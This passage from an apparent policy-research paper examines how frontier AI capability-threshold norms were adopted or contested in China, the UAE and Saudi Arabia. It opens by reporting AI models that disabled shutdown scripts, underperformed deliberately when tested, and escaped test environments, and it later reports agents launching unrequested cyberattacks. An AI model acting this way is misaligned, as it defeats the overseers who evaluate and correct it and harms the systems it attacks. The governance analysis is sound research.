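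The framework is more specific about loss of control than official speeches are. One of its five principles is to keep AI under human control at all times. A boxed passage describes models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and others that deliberately did worse when they detected a test. Some models broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems. TC260 notes that such behavior makes safety evaluations less reliable. This is a serious problem for any capability threshold, because a model that hides an ability may appear to be below the threshold.

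The commitment on catastrophic risk is less developed. TC260 calls for research into shared principles for dealing with it, which implies that these have not yet been agreed.

A capability threshold would most likely belong in Version 3.0's grading system. Version 3.0 grades risks by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use, following principles set out in an appendix, and matches the response to the grade. Level of intelligence is close to capability, but it is only one of the three dimensions. This is sensible for most AI products. For example, a hospital's diagnostic system could reasonably receive a higher grade than a more capable model that a few people use to write poetry.

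Scale of use is a less useful measure for the dangers that frontier frameworks address, because a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen is dangerous even with a single user. The Carnegie Endowment describes the grading scheme in version 2.0 as a rubric that sector regulators should adapt to their own fields. A banking regulator can grade a system that approves loans, but an unreleased general-purpose model doesn't belong to any sector, so it is unclear which regulator would grade it.

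None of the five principles names a capability that would by itself block a release, so the framework has no working threshold. A regulator could add one by barring the release of systems at the highest level of intelligence until certain safeguards were in place.

Other parts of the framework have little to do with the threshold norm. Under supply-chain risks, TC260 lists the use of technological monopolies and export controls by "certain countries", which could cut off chips, software and services. The framework classes this as a safety risk inherent in AI, in the same group as flaws in chips and software components. This grouping is more natural in Chinese than in English because *anquan* means both safety and security, but it still adds a long-standing priority, independence from foreign technology, to a document about AI safety. The addition does not weaken the threshold norm, though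 it allows a ministry to count securing a supply of chips as work on "AI safety".

In a CCTV News report that China National Radio republished in September 2026, one expert, Li Yangchun, described how officials expect to check compliance through a combination of company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Another official, Wang Zhiwei, said regular professional testing of safety guardrails was urgently needed. Inspections may therefore begin before the thresholds are set.

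The table compares the three documents with the Seoul commitments. "Kept" means only that the element appears in both texts, since similar wording does not prove that the Chinese drafters took the element from Seoul.

| Document | Kept | Added | Cut | Can a capability finding stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Industry Alliance commitments | Testing before and after release | Remedies for security holes, attention to misuse in frontier fields | Thresholds, the promise not to deploy | No |
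| Shanghai framework | Thresholds, suspension above them | Yellow lines, three zones, E-T-C analysis | A promise by any particular developer | Yes, if a developer adopts it |
| Framework 3.0 | Safeguards that rise with risk, concern about loss of control | Grading by scenario and scale, sandboxes, export controls as a risk | Developers' own thresholds and promises | Not under its principles alone |

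It is doubtful that Framework 3.0 localizes the threshold norm at all. Localization means reworking a foreign norm, but risk grading in China has domestic origins. Zhang and colleagues trace "classified and graded regulation" to Chinese scholarship, including work by Xue Lan that matches regulatory tools to types of AI risk. TC260 may simply have extended a familiar method to a new technology. In that case, the framework is better evidence that China had a practice the threshold norm could build on than that the norm had spread there.

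### Thresholds as emergency preparedness

Zhang and colleagues deliberately try to graft threshold policies onto China's own system for managing emergencies, arguing that China should adopt them because they would fill a gap in that system. Acharya describes a similar tactic in the Soviet Union, where supporters of a purely defensive military posture revived a defensive tradition from Soviet history so that the idea would not look like a Western import.

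Frontier AI safety measures have a solid local base in China's emergency management system, which has been unified since the early 2000s. The Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases. In February 2025, a new national plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as events to monitor and prevent. TC260 then used the same four phases in its guidelines for generative AI emergencies. Zhang and colleagues fit frontier AI measures into each phase.

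| Phase | What AI developers and regulators would do |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Set capability thresholds with safeguards attached, share information about threats, open channels to the authorities |
| Monitoring and early warning | Test models regularly for dangerous capabilities, watch for suspicious queries, look for AI systems copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Restrict or suspend access to a dangerous model, fix the fault, report the incident |
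| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate without seeking to blame, update safety policies, rehearse past incidents |

The core of a threshold policy belongs in the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues compare it to a building code that prevents fires rather than a fire escape that limits the losses. This is a real graft, because the Chinese norm of preparing for disasters gives officials their own reason to want thresholds, even if they don't share Californian estimates of how likely a catastrophe is.

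Localizing the norm this way could also lose its most important part, which is that developers are responsible for the hazard and can decide not to release a model. Zhang and colleagues liken capability tests to earthquake monitoring, but nobody can prevent an earthquake. An official who thinks of dangerous capabilities as a natural hazard might build an excellent warning system and never ask which developers are causing the hazard.

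The response to OpenClaw shows this reactive side of the system. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. Central regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned enterprises, citing data security, and the AI Industry Alliance advised organizations to monitor agents and shut down any that behaved abnormally. These responses were quick and fairly sensible, but they came after release and dealt with who could use the tool rather than whether it should have been published.

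To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues would add the threshold policy to the registration that Chinese law already requires. To get approval, a developer would have to maintain a policy listing several dangerous capabilities beyond those of its current model and the safeguards it would add for each. The model would also have to pass tests for catastrophic risk, perhaps the Shanghai laboratory's, in addition to the current security assessment. A finding that a model had a dangerous capability could then legally block its release, which is a stronger restriction than any in the Seoul commitments.

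This version would prune a good deal of the norm. The developer's voluntary promise would become a duty to the state, and its policy would be kept with its compliance records, where the public might never see it. If the policy stayed unpublished, METR and SaferAI could not grade it. But the core of the norm would survive, and Chinese institutions would decide how it worked, so this proposal comes closer than any other Chinese text to localization in Acharya's sense.

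It is still only a proposal, and it meets some of Acharya's conditions better than others. The existing system is strong but has not caught up with catastrophic AI risk, and it offers an obvious place to graft the idea. Xue Lan could be an influential advocate. He has written on reforming emergency management and in 2024 joined Andrew Yao in calling for governments to prepare for AI emergencies. The paper has weaker local credentials. Four of its six authors are at Tsinghua, Tongji and Fudan universities, but the other two are at Williams College and Oxford, and British-based organizations funded part of the work. An unfriendly official could dismiss it much as ASEAN's ministers dismissed Pitsuwan.

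Chinese companies could also localize the norm without waiting for a regulator. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy would meet the criterion if the company can refuse to approve a model in the top risk tier because of the model's capabilities.

For the state, the nearest precedent is discouraging. In a draft standard for generative AI circulated in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, TC260 told developers to watch for long-term risks, including AI that copies itself, writes malware or helps make biological or chemical weapons. The national standard it issued in April 2025 listed 31 categories of risk, covering content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. The drafters evidently knew about the dangers that concern frontier developers but left them out of the tests a model has to pass.

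## Outside incentives and adoption in the Gulf

G42, the only Gulf company on METR's list of published frameworks, had an obvious reason to please Americans because it wanted advanced American chips, which suppliers can send to Abu Dhabi only with US government licenses. If any adoption of the threshold norm was a response to an outside reward, G42's probably was. Scholars use the term "conditionality" for cases where an outside reward or penalty that depends on adoption brings it about.

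### Adopting a rule for a reward

The standard account is Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier's external incentives model. *Governance by Conditionality* (2004) studied how Central and Eastern European countries adopted European Union rules before joining. The EU gave aid, trade and eventually membership only to governments that complied. Under the model, a government adopts a rule when the reward outweighs the domestic drawbacks.

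Adoption is more likely when the condition is clear, the reward is large and comes soon, and few people with the power to block the change would lose by it. The government must also believe that it will get the reward if it complies and not otherwise. The incentive is weaker if the government is offered something similar elsewhere on easier terms.

Slovakia shows that a government's response to outside incentives depends on what it would lose at home by complying. In 1997 EU leaders left Slovakia out of the first round of membership talks because of its democratic record under Vladimír Mečiar. Membership was an enormous reward, but Mečiar's methods helped keep him in power and he did not give them up. The government that replaced him in 1998 had much less to lose from reform and changed course quickly.

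The condition for adoption can be written as a simple inequality. Let B be the value of the reward, C the cost of adopting, p₁ the chance of getting the reward with adoption and p₀ the chance without it. Adoption pays when

(p₁ − p₀) × B > C.

If the reward will arrive anyway, p₁ equals p₀ and there is no incentive to adopt, however large B is.

Conditionality differs from strategic mimicry because an adopter seeking an outside reward may fully intend to comply. Lithuania, for example, agreed to close its Soviet-built nuclear plant at Ignalina as a condition of joining the EU. It shut both reactors even though the plant supplied most of the country's electricity, and it closed the second one five years after becoming a member. Whether an adopter complies in practice or only on paper depends largely on what the party offering the reward checks.

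### What G42 promised

G42 set capability thresholds for biological and cyber threats. A model reaches the biological threshold if it could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or could help design new weapons that do much more damage. It reaches the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks that could cause critical damage.

G42 announced, not quite accurately, that its thresholds also covered "autonomous decision-making risks". The passages quoted in SaferAI's study, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, list autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as things G42 may add later.

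G42 tests models in two stages. For biology, it first runs language models on public question sets such as LAB-Bench and WMDP-Bio. The second stage compares a model's answers about weapons development with those of experts, and might include safe laboratory experiments that people do with and without the model's help. For cyberattacks, the first stage uses the public tests Cybench and eyeballvul, and the second has the model try to break into secured targets in a safe environment. But SaferAI notes that G42 never says what score would be worrying, so much depends on the judgment of whoever reads the results.

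Each threshold requires two sets of measures, both at the second of four levels. Deployment measures guard against misuse by customers. At Level 2, they include real-time monitoring and filtering of prompts, and should prevent even a determined user from reliably getting weapons advice. Security measures guard against theft of the model. At Level 2, they should make it highly unlikely that criminals, terrorists or state-sponsored groups could obtain the weights. G42 requires both sets to be in place before a model reaches either threshold. If the deployment measures are not ready, G42 must restrict the model's release. If the security measures are not ready, it must pause further development.

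G42 therefore has a capability-threshold framework, and a finding about a model's capabilities can stop its release. The higher levels are less developed. No current threshold leads to Level 3 or Level 4, and their security goals are almost identical, since both call for resisting concerted, state-supported attempts at theft. G42 promises to define a more advanced threshold once a model reaches a current one.

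A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees all this. Its four members are G42 executives: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. The board is to receive internal reports on capability tests at least every six months. Its leader, Andrew Jackson, was in charge of holding back dangerous models while also serving as chief executive of Inception, the G42 company that built the Arabic language model Jais.

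Outside checks could make up for some of that. G42 promised independent internal audits, an external review every year and a public transparency report. SaferAI gave G42 the highest mark of any company for external audits. Anthropic also commits to roughly annual outside reviews, but those reviews cover only whether it followed its procedures.

G42 scored 24% in that study, ranking third of the twelve companies, after Anthropic and OpenAI. It scored highest on governance (38%) and lowest on identifying risks (17%). SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, so it is unsurprising that the framework did fairly well on SaferAI's criteria.

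### How much G42 borrowed

The nearest Western counterpart to G42's biological threshold is in the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR quotes in its March 2025 comparison. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, an undated template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, is also a close match.

| | G42 | OpenAI, first version | METR's template |
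|---|---|---|---|
| Help for beginners | Someone with only introductory biology experience could develop a biological weapon | Anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, could create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat | A nontechnical person could develop, acquire or deploy a chemical or biological weapon |
| Help with worse weapons | The model could help design novel biological weapons with much greater potential for damage | An expert could develop a novel threat | Experts could develop a weapon of the highest severity |
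| What follows | Level 2 deployment and security measures | No release until safeguards bring the risk down to "medium" | Robust safeguards before release, and security against most cybercriminals and insiders |

All three treat a model as dangerous if it helps beginners make a weapon or makes a worse one possible. G42's wording about introductory biology is very close to OpenAI's. G42 narrowed the threshold to biology, leaving out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, although its Level 2 safeguards are supposed to block advice on all of them.

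G42's framework and the template share more than thresholds. Both use LAB-Bench, Cybench and eyeballvul, run cheap tests before expensive ones, and call for a yearly outside audit. Eyeballvul is obscure enough that it is unlikely to appear in both documents by coincidence. METR may have given G42 the template, or used its work with G42 to improve the template.

G42 did adapt some of this to its own business. In its template, METR warns that models trained on biological data may need extra measures, but leaves those for another document. G42, which has large interests in health care and genomics, included tests for models trained on DNA, proteins and chemical molecules. It also conceded that there was less research to draw on for such models, which a company that was only copying would probably have left out.

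Even G42's statement of values looks borrowed from Microsoft, a major investor in the company. G42's summary page lists fairness, reliability, safety, privacy, security and inclusiveness. Microsoft's published principles for responsible AI begin with the same values in the same order.

### What happened after publication

G42 planned to introduce the framework in stages. The governance board and basic security would come in the first six months, and wider safeguards and red-teaming by the end of the first year, in February 2026. The first annual review and transparency report should have come at about the same time.

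G42's summary page that month still listed annual transparency reports among its practices but did not mention a published one. The external review is harder to check because G42 promised only to have one, so it could have taken place in private. There is also no sign that G42 revised the framework in its first ten months. The passages METR quoted in December 2025 match those it quoted in March, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all issued new versions of their own frameworks in between.

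G42's clearest step was launching the X-Risks Leaderboard, a public platform that compares models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. This is more than most signatories offered in early 2025. But the leaderboard's rankings do not determine whether G42 may release a model, and neither the launch announcement nor the summary page names a G42 model that had undergone the framework's tests.

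G42's framework had a natural first case in September 2025, when the company and Abu Dhabi's AI university, MBZUAI, released K2 Think, a reasoning model that anyone can download. Its developers reported tests of whether it refused dangerous requests and resisted jailbreaks. These tests measure how a model behaves, while G42's thresholds concern what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals. Under the framework, only models at the lowest security level are candidates for open release, so if G42 applied it, the company must have judged K2 Think to be below both thresholds. That judgment is plausible for a fairly small model built on one of Alibaba's, but a short published assessment would have been better evidence that the framework was in use.

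SaferAI found no framework from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), Abu Dhabi's other Seoul signatory. TII kept releasing its Falcon models for download, though most of the recent ones were small. Their size makes the missing framework less dangerous but does not excuse it, because TII could have kept its promise with a short document explaining why its models were below any sensible threshold.

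Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, made no such promise. It was founded in May 2025, a year after the Seoul summit. It develops Arabic language models and is building large data centers. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks, and Humain was not among them.

### American money and American chips

The case for conditionality begins with G42's dependence on the United States. In October 2023 Washington extended its licensing rules for advanced AI chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, partly out of concern that China would get the chips or access to them. G42 had used Huawei equipment and owned stakes in Chinese companies, so it had to convince American officials that it was a safe customer. Over the following months it said it would phase out Chinese hardware, and its investment fund sold its Chinese holdings. Microsoft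 then bought a stake in G42.

| Date | American investment and chips | Safety commitments |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US licensing rules extended to the UAE and Saudi Arabia | |
| April 2024 | Microsoft announces a $1.5 billion investment in G42 | |
| May 2024 | | G42 and TII sign at Seoul |
| January 2025 | Biden administration issues a rule capping chip exports to most countries, including the UAE | |
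| February 2025 | | G42 publishes its framework |
| May 2025 | Trump administration drops the rule, Humain announces a deal for Nvidia chips, and G42 and American partners announce the Stargate UAE data center | |
| November 2025 | US Commerce Department approves up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, or the equivalent, each for G42 and Humain | |

G42 signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul five weeks after its deal with Microsoft. *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (Stickings, 2024) called it "Microsoft-backed". G42's announcement of its framework also mentioned its partnerships with Microsoft and four chip designers, Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm. Stargate UAE followed within four months. One reading is that G42 adopted the threshold norm to give Americans another reason to trust it.

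Microsoft's agreement with G42 is a more direct link. Microsoft said the agreement was binding, was developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments, and covered the "responsible" development of AI and compliance with security and trade rules. Somebody on the American side therefore wanted assurances about how G42 would build AI as well as where its chips would go.

### Did chip access cause the framework?

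The dates are weaker evidence that outside incentives drove adoption than they seem. Microsoft invested in G42 before G42 signed the commitments, so G42 was no longer waiting for that money when it signed, though it may have been waiting for further chip licenses. The Paris summit deadline is an even simpler explanation for why G42 published its safety framework in February 2025, and several Western companies that had no trouble buying chips met the same deadline.

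The timing was also poor if G42 wanted a reward from Washington. It published its framework seventeen days after Donald Trump returned to office, and his administration at first dismissed AI safety. G42 may have done most of the work under Joe Biden, when a framework could have seemed more useful. But after Trump took office, it could have quietly let the deadline pass, as TII did.

Conditionality also requires the party offering the reward to ask for the behavior. The British and South Korean governments asked for frameworks, but they could not license American chips. The US government could, but its public conditions were mainly about other things. When the Commerce Department approved the exports to G42 and Humain in November 2025, it required both companies to meet strict security and reporting standards. A company can meet such standards without testing whether its models could help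 someone make a pathogen.

Conditionality explains G42's break with China much better than it explains the framework. American officials and politicians had made clear that they objected to the company's Chinese ties, the reward for cutting them was large, and G42 gave up suppliers and investments to get it. Huawei was an alternative supplier, which should have weakened the American offer, but Nvidia's chips were much better.

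Part of the framework does match American concerns. SaferAI gave G42 the highest score of the twelve companies for describing how secure its models should be at each level of capability, which would have pleased an American official worried about Chinese theft. Yet G42's summary has no rule about who may buy or rent its computing power, an obvious addition if it were meant for that official. The focus on security could also have other explanations, since METR's template requires strong security and any company with valuable models has its own reasons to protect them.

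Humain provides the best test. In November 2025 it received approval for the same number of chips as G42, on the same day and under similar conditions, although it had not signed at Seoul and was not on METR's list. In the inequality, p₁ and p₀ seem to have been about equal by then. This is strong evidence that a framework was not a condition of access under the Trump administration.

It is weaker evidence about what G42 expected when it signed, and the framework was cheap. Suppose access to chips was worth $1 billion to G42, and writing a framework and setting up a committee cost $5 million. The framework would pay for itself if it raised the chance of access by more than half a percentage point. A sensible executive could have approved it on little more than a hunch that it would please Microsoft or the Commerce Department. The same hunch would not justify holding back a valuable model,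 so an adopter with this motive might well write a good document and do much less to carry it out.

American influence may still have played a part, but more loosely than the external incentives model describes. G42 wanted Americans to trust it, and it could see that a framework would help without anyone stating a condition.

Learning from outside experts explains the content of G42's framework better than any reward does. G42 started with a list of dangers that included autonomous operation in specialized fields, then worked with METR and SaferAI to narrow it based on each danger's potential impact and how feasible it was to measure. Their advice seems to have changed what G42 thought a framework should cover. But companies usually bring in METR after deciding to write a framework, so learning explains less about why G42 wanted one.

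A wish to be seen as a responsible center for AI probably explains more of that decision. G42 called itself a leader in AI governance and one of the first AI firms in the Middle East to introduce such a framework. Cabral suggested in *Abu Dhabi’s G42 launches AI safety framework* that it could be a model for others. G42 also said the framework reinforced its commitment to the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which the UAE and other governments had signed. G42 was speaking somewhat as if it were the state, which is understandable because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

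TII is a problem for this explanation because it is part of the Abu Dhabi government. If the emirate had wanted a reputation for responsible AI badly enough, it could have told TII to write a short safety framework. Unlike TII, G42 had American investors and huge plans for data centers that needed American chips, which supports some role for outside incentives. But G42 also had staff whose job was responsible AI and help from two outside organizations, which may be enough to explain the difference.

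G42's framework shows little sign of localization. G42 took its thresholds, tests and apparently its principles from American sources. The most plausible local addition is in the Level 2 safeguards, which list misinformation, fraud and illicit images alongside weapons advice and cyberattacks. The addition may reflect Emirati law, which is strict about false information online, but it could just as easily come from an ordinary content policy, since American companies filter much the same material.

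The agreement behind Microsoft's investment in G42 might help explain why the company adopted a frontier safety framework, but its full text is not public. A clause requiring the framework would be direct evidence of conditionality. If the clauses on responsible AI cover only matters such as privacy and human rights, the investment would look much more like background to G42's decision than a reward for it.

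## Contestation of the norm by its originators and its adopters

G42's biological threshold closely resembles one in the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI replaced in April 2025, about two months after G42 published. The replacement created differences between the two companies' frameworks that G42 did nothing to cause. One-way models of diffusion, in which adopters receive a finished norm and then keep, trim or ignore it, don't account for such changes by the originator. A researcher using one would measure how far G42 has departed from a version that OpenAI itself has abandoned.

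*Norm diffusion in cyber governance* (Chen and Gao, 2024) uses the political scientist Carla Winston's more flexible description of a norm as a loose cluster of a problem, a value that separates good conduct from bad, and the behavior that the value calls for. For the threshold norm, the problem is severe danger from advanced models. The value is that developers should not impose that danger on everyone else, and the behavior is to set thresholds and hold back models that cross them until safeguards are ready. People can accept the problem and still argue about the behavior, before or after they adopt the norm.

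Contestation is open dispute over whether a norm is valid or how it applies. Antje Wiener's *A Theory of Contestation* (2014) made the idea central to research on norms. Wiener treats such dispute as normal and often healthy, because a norm is more legitimate if the people who live under it can challenge it.

Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann were less sure that contestation is always healthy. Their *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020) distinguishes disputes over a norm's application from disputes over its validity. People who dispute a norm's application accept that it binds them but disagree about whether it covers a particular case or what it requires there. These disputes can strengthen the norm, since both sides have to spell out what it demands. People who dispute its validity deny that its central claim should bind anyone, and the norm weakens if enough people do this.

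Japan, for example, caught whales under an exception for scientific research for about thirty years after the international ban on commercial whaling took effect, and critics argued that the research was a pretext. That dispute was mostly about how the ban applied. In 2019 Japan rejected the ban itself by leaving the International Whaling Commission and resuming commercial hunting.

### How the originators revised their frameworks

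Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all rewrote parts of their frameworks in 2025 and 2026.

| Date | Developer | Change | Type of dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added recommended security levels and an approach to models that deceive their operators | Application |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Added a further weapons threshold and divided its threshold for AI that automates AI research | Application |
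| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk | Application |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | Application, close to validity |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its coverage of models that resist human control | Application |
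| February 2026 | Anthropic | Withdrew its promise to pause regardless of what competitors do | Validity of the unconditional promise |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on manipulation. OpenAI left it to its ordinary usage policies, and five months later Google DeepMind set a capability threshold for it. They disagree about whether manipulation belongs in the same category as bioweapons, but both hold that some capabilities should trigger safeguards. DeepSeek's policy covers harmful manipulation, which puts it closer to Google DeepMind's framework than to OpenAI's. But DeepSeek could just as easily have taken the idea from the state-backed laboratory in Shanghai, whose framework also covers manipulation.

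OpenAI's clause about rivals is harder to classify. OpenAI said it would use the clause only after confirming that the risks had really changed and publicly announcing the adjustment, and that it would still keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Given these conditions, the clause is probably still an argument about how the norm applies.

Anthropic went further with the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the most demanding safeguards are mainly in the second category. It reasoned that if careful developers paused by themselves, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also promised regular public reports on risk.

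Anthropic still accepts the problem and the value. But the Seoul promise had no exception for competition, which is when a company loses the most by keeping a promise to stop. In its revision, Anthropic therefore disputes whether an unconditional promise is right at all. But it announced the change, which let others object and is better for the norm than quietly ignoring the old text.

A Chinese developer that copied Anthropic's policy in 2024 would have adopted a commitment to stop, while one that copied the 2026 version would adopt more reporting and a much weaker commitment. The weaker version especially suits followers, because a company several months behind the frontier can nearly always name a rival with an equally capable model on the market. If that rival's weights are free to download, the follower can also argue that holding back would protect nobody. American companies can make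 the same argument about Chinese open models. If every developer promises to stop only if the others do, they can all keep their promises without any of them stopping.

Anthropic's position changed again in September 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) reports that in January he had called slowing down basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed. He now wanted developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities voluntarily, because AI was speeding up the design of its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, including one on the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Puel calls this the first time a laboratory has committed to such measures without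 waiting for others, though the measures are modest. Not all of the originators' revisions have weakened the norm, but they mean that adopters are copying a norm that keeps changing.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Adopters can contest a norm by making their own rules alongside it. Acharya's *Norm Subsidiarity and Regional Orders* (2011) calls this norm subsidiarity, the process by which weaker actors make rules to protect their autonomy when stronger ones dominate, neglect or abuse them. At the Bandung Conference of 1955, for instance, newly independent Asian and African states promoted a norm against joining military pacts that served the interests of the great powers. Subsidiarity is aimed at outsiders, whereas in localization, which Acharya also theorized, local actors rework a foreign norm for use at home.

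The World AI Cooperation Organization is the obvious candidate in AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) traces it to a proposal by Premier Li Qiang in July 2025, which Xi Jinping took up at a summit of Pacific economies later that year, and presents it as part of a Chinese ambition to build alternative institutions for governing AI. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and the organization will have its headquarters in Shanghai. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo et al., 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia among the reported founders, but no major Western democracy.

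Some of this contestation fits subsidiarity well. The summits that produced the Seoul commitments gave developing countries little say over frontier safety, and many of those countries have other priorities in AI diplomacy. In consultations before the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Tanner and colleagues report, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A government with no frontier developer has much more use for trained engineers than for a capability threshold. Xi offered 5,000 training places over five years.

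China, however, is not weak. A UN scientific panel put China's share of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 15%, against 75% for the United States. China is therefore weaker than its rival but vastly stronger than Laos, another reported founder of the Shanghai-based organization. By joining, Laos may just be exchanging one dominant power for another.

The new body also has no rule about dangerous capabilities, so it does not contradict the threshold norm, though it competes with it for attention and for the right to convene governments. Graylin and colleagues set out a competitive interpretation, that China wants to set standards before the UN can produce anything binding, and a cooperative one, that the organization's training and access to computing complement a fund the UN has proposed. Graylin thinks the first is right about China's intent and the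 second about the substance of the organization's work. Governments may not see joining as a choice between blocs. Kazakhstan reportedly helped found the organization in July, a few weeks after it joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI.

### The precedent in cyber governance

China has tried to spread its own norms before, in internet governance. Chen and Gao studied these attempts using official documents from 2010 to 2023 and interviews in China. They found three core values: each state's sovereignty over its own cyberspace, rule-making by governments through the UN, and a balance between security and development.

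The World Internet Conference is a close parallel to the new AI organization. China began hosting it in Wuzhen in 2014, and many attendees did not sign that year's poorly drafted declaration. In 2022 China turned the conference into an international organization based in Beijing. A year later it had 110 members from 23 countries and regions. The AI body has moved faster, going from proposal to signatures in a year, and its members are states.

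China has also answered American initiatives directly. In August 2020 the State Department launched the Clean Network to keep Chinese technology out of global supply chains. A month later China announced its Global Initiative on Data Security, and in 2021 it made a similar agreement with the League of Arab States, whose members include the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Chen and Gao place the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative in the same series.

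Countries that already shared China's views, such as those in the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, endorsed cyber sovereignty, but most Western states rejected the code of conduct that China and Russia brought to the UN in 2011. At the UN's telecommunications agency, observers complained that some Chinese proposals were of low quality, and a Chinese official told Chen and Gao that the country was still learning the rules there. Chen and Gao concluded that China's ambition and ability to fundamentally change the system remained modest, partly because it preferred to work through existing bodies.

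If AI follows the same course, China will gather support among friendly governments and add its own priorities to international texts without displacing the threshold norm. The most likely dispute is over who sets the thresholds. In internet governance, China objected to companies and civil society making rules on equal terms with states, and capability-threshold frameworks began as rules that companies wrote for themselves. China could accept that a dangerous capability should stop a release and still insist that a ministry make the decision.

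### Openness as a source of safety

Some Chinese arguments come closer to the core of the norm because they challenge the idea that withholding a model makes people safer. Popa reports that Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, argued for openness in an internal memo of July 2026, saying that real safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight. On this view, technological barriers cannot replace them.

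The serious argument for open models is that outsiders can inspect them and find their flaws, defenders can use them without asking a rival for permission, and one company's failure does not disable every system. *美前国防官员撰文炒作“中国AI威胁”* (Suo, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made much the same case, so the view is not uniquely Chinese. The best evidence for the argument comes from the attack on Hugging Face. The Straits Times reports that the company used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 to analyze the intrusion after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful.

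But GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in SaferAI's test, and the permissiveness that helped Hugging Face would also help an attacker. Openness helps expose flaws but makes capabilities hard to contain, since nobody can recall a downloaded model. G42's limits on open release reflect this concern.

The argument disputes the norm's validity if it means that openness makes every model safer, because no finding about capabilities should then ever stop a release. If openness is a sensible default with exceptions for the most dangerous models, the dispute is about where to put the threshold. A month after the memo, Tang's company delayed the open release of GLM-5.3, so it seems to allow exceptions in practice. Wang Yiwei, an international relations scholar at Renmin University, told Suo that China was right to choose open source but should face up to its security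 risks and control them through rules and cooperation.

Hu (2026) made a harsher argument in the state-run Science and Technology Daily. *正听丨谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？* called American limits on releasing advanced models "America First" under the banner of safety. Hu's examples were from June 2026, when the Commerce Department temporarily barred all foreign institutions and nationals from using two Anthropic models, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners that the US government had vetted. Hu has a point about the Anthropic case, because a rule based on nationality blocks a hospital in Toronto but not a criminal in Texas. However, Hu accuses Washington of using safety as a pretext without addressing whether restrictions could ever be justified, or what a developer should do with a model that really is too dangerous to release widely.

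Commercial motives explain some of the enthusiasm for openness. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories earn little from text models at home and increasingly depend on foreign customers. Laboratory leaders told them they felt no government pressure to close their models. At the time, however, officials were reportedly considering export limits on the best models, which would be the kind of restriction Hu condemned.

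### A "Cold War playbook"

Amodei's September essay brought many of these complaints together. It called for slowing frontier AI development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it. Amodei also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He expected these controls to widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years, but acknowledged that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

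The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, responded by calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" and saying its real purpose was to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance.

The full Chinese text, which circulated as Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), concedes that rapid progress in AI has brought safety risks and a danger of losing control, and calls these a problem for all humanity. It objects to Amodei's sequence, in which America first cuts China off to gain a lead and then negotiates a joint slowdown on conditions. It adds that excluding China would make loss of control more likely. Global Times thus used the danger that the norm is meant to address as an argument against the proposal, but did not mention capability thresholds.

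Other Chinese critics questioned the motives of the norm's sponsor, Anthropic. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that companies gain from making AI look more dangerous than it is, but warned that long-term risks should be taken seriously. Critics could point to Anthropic's own *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, which argues that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

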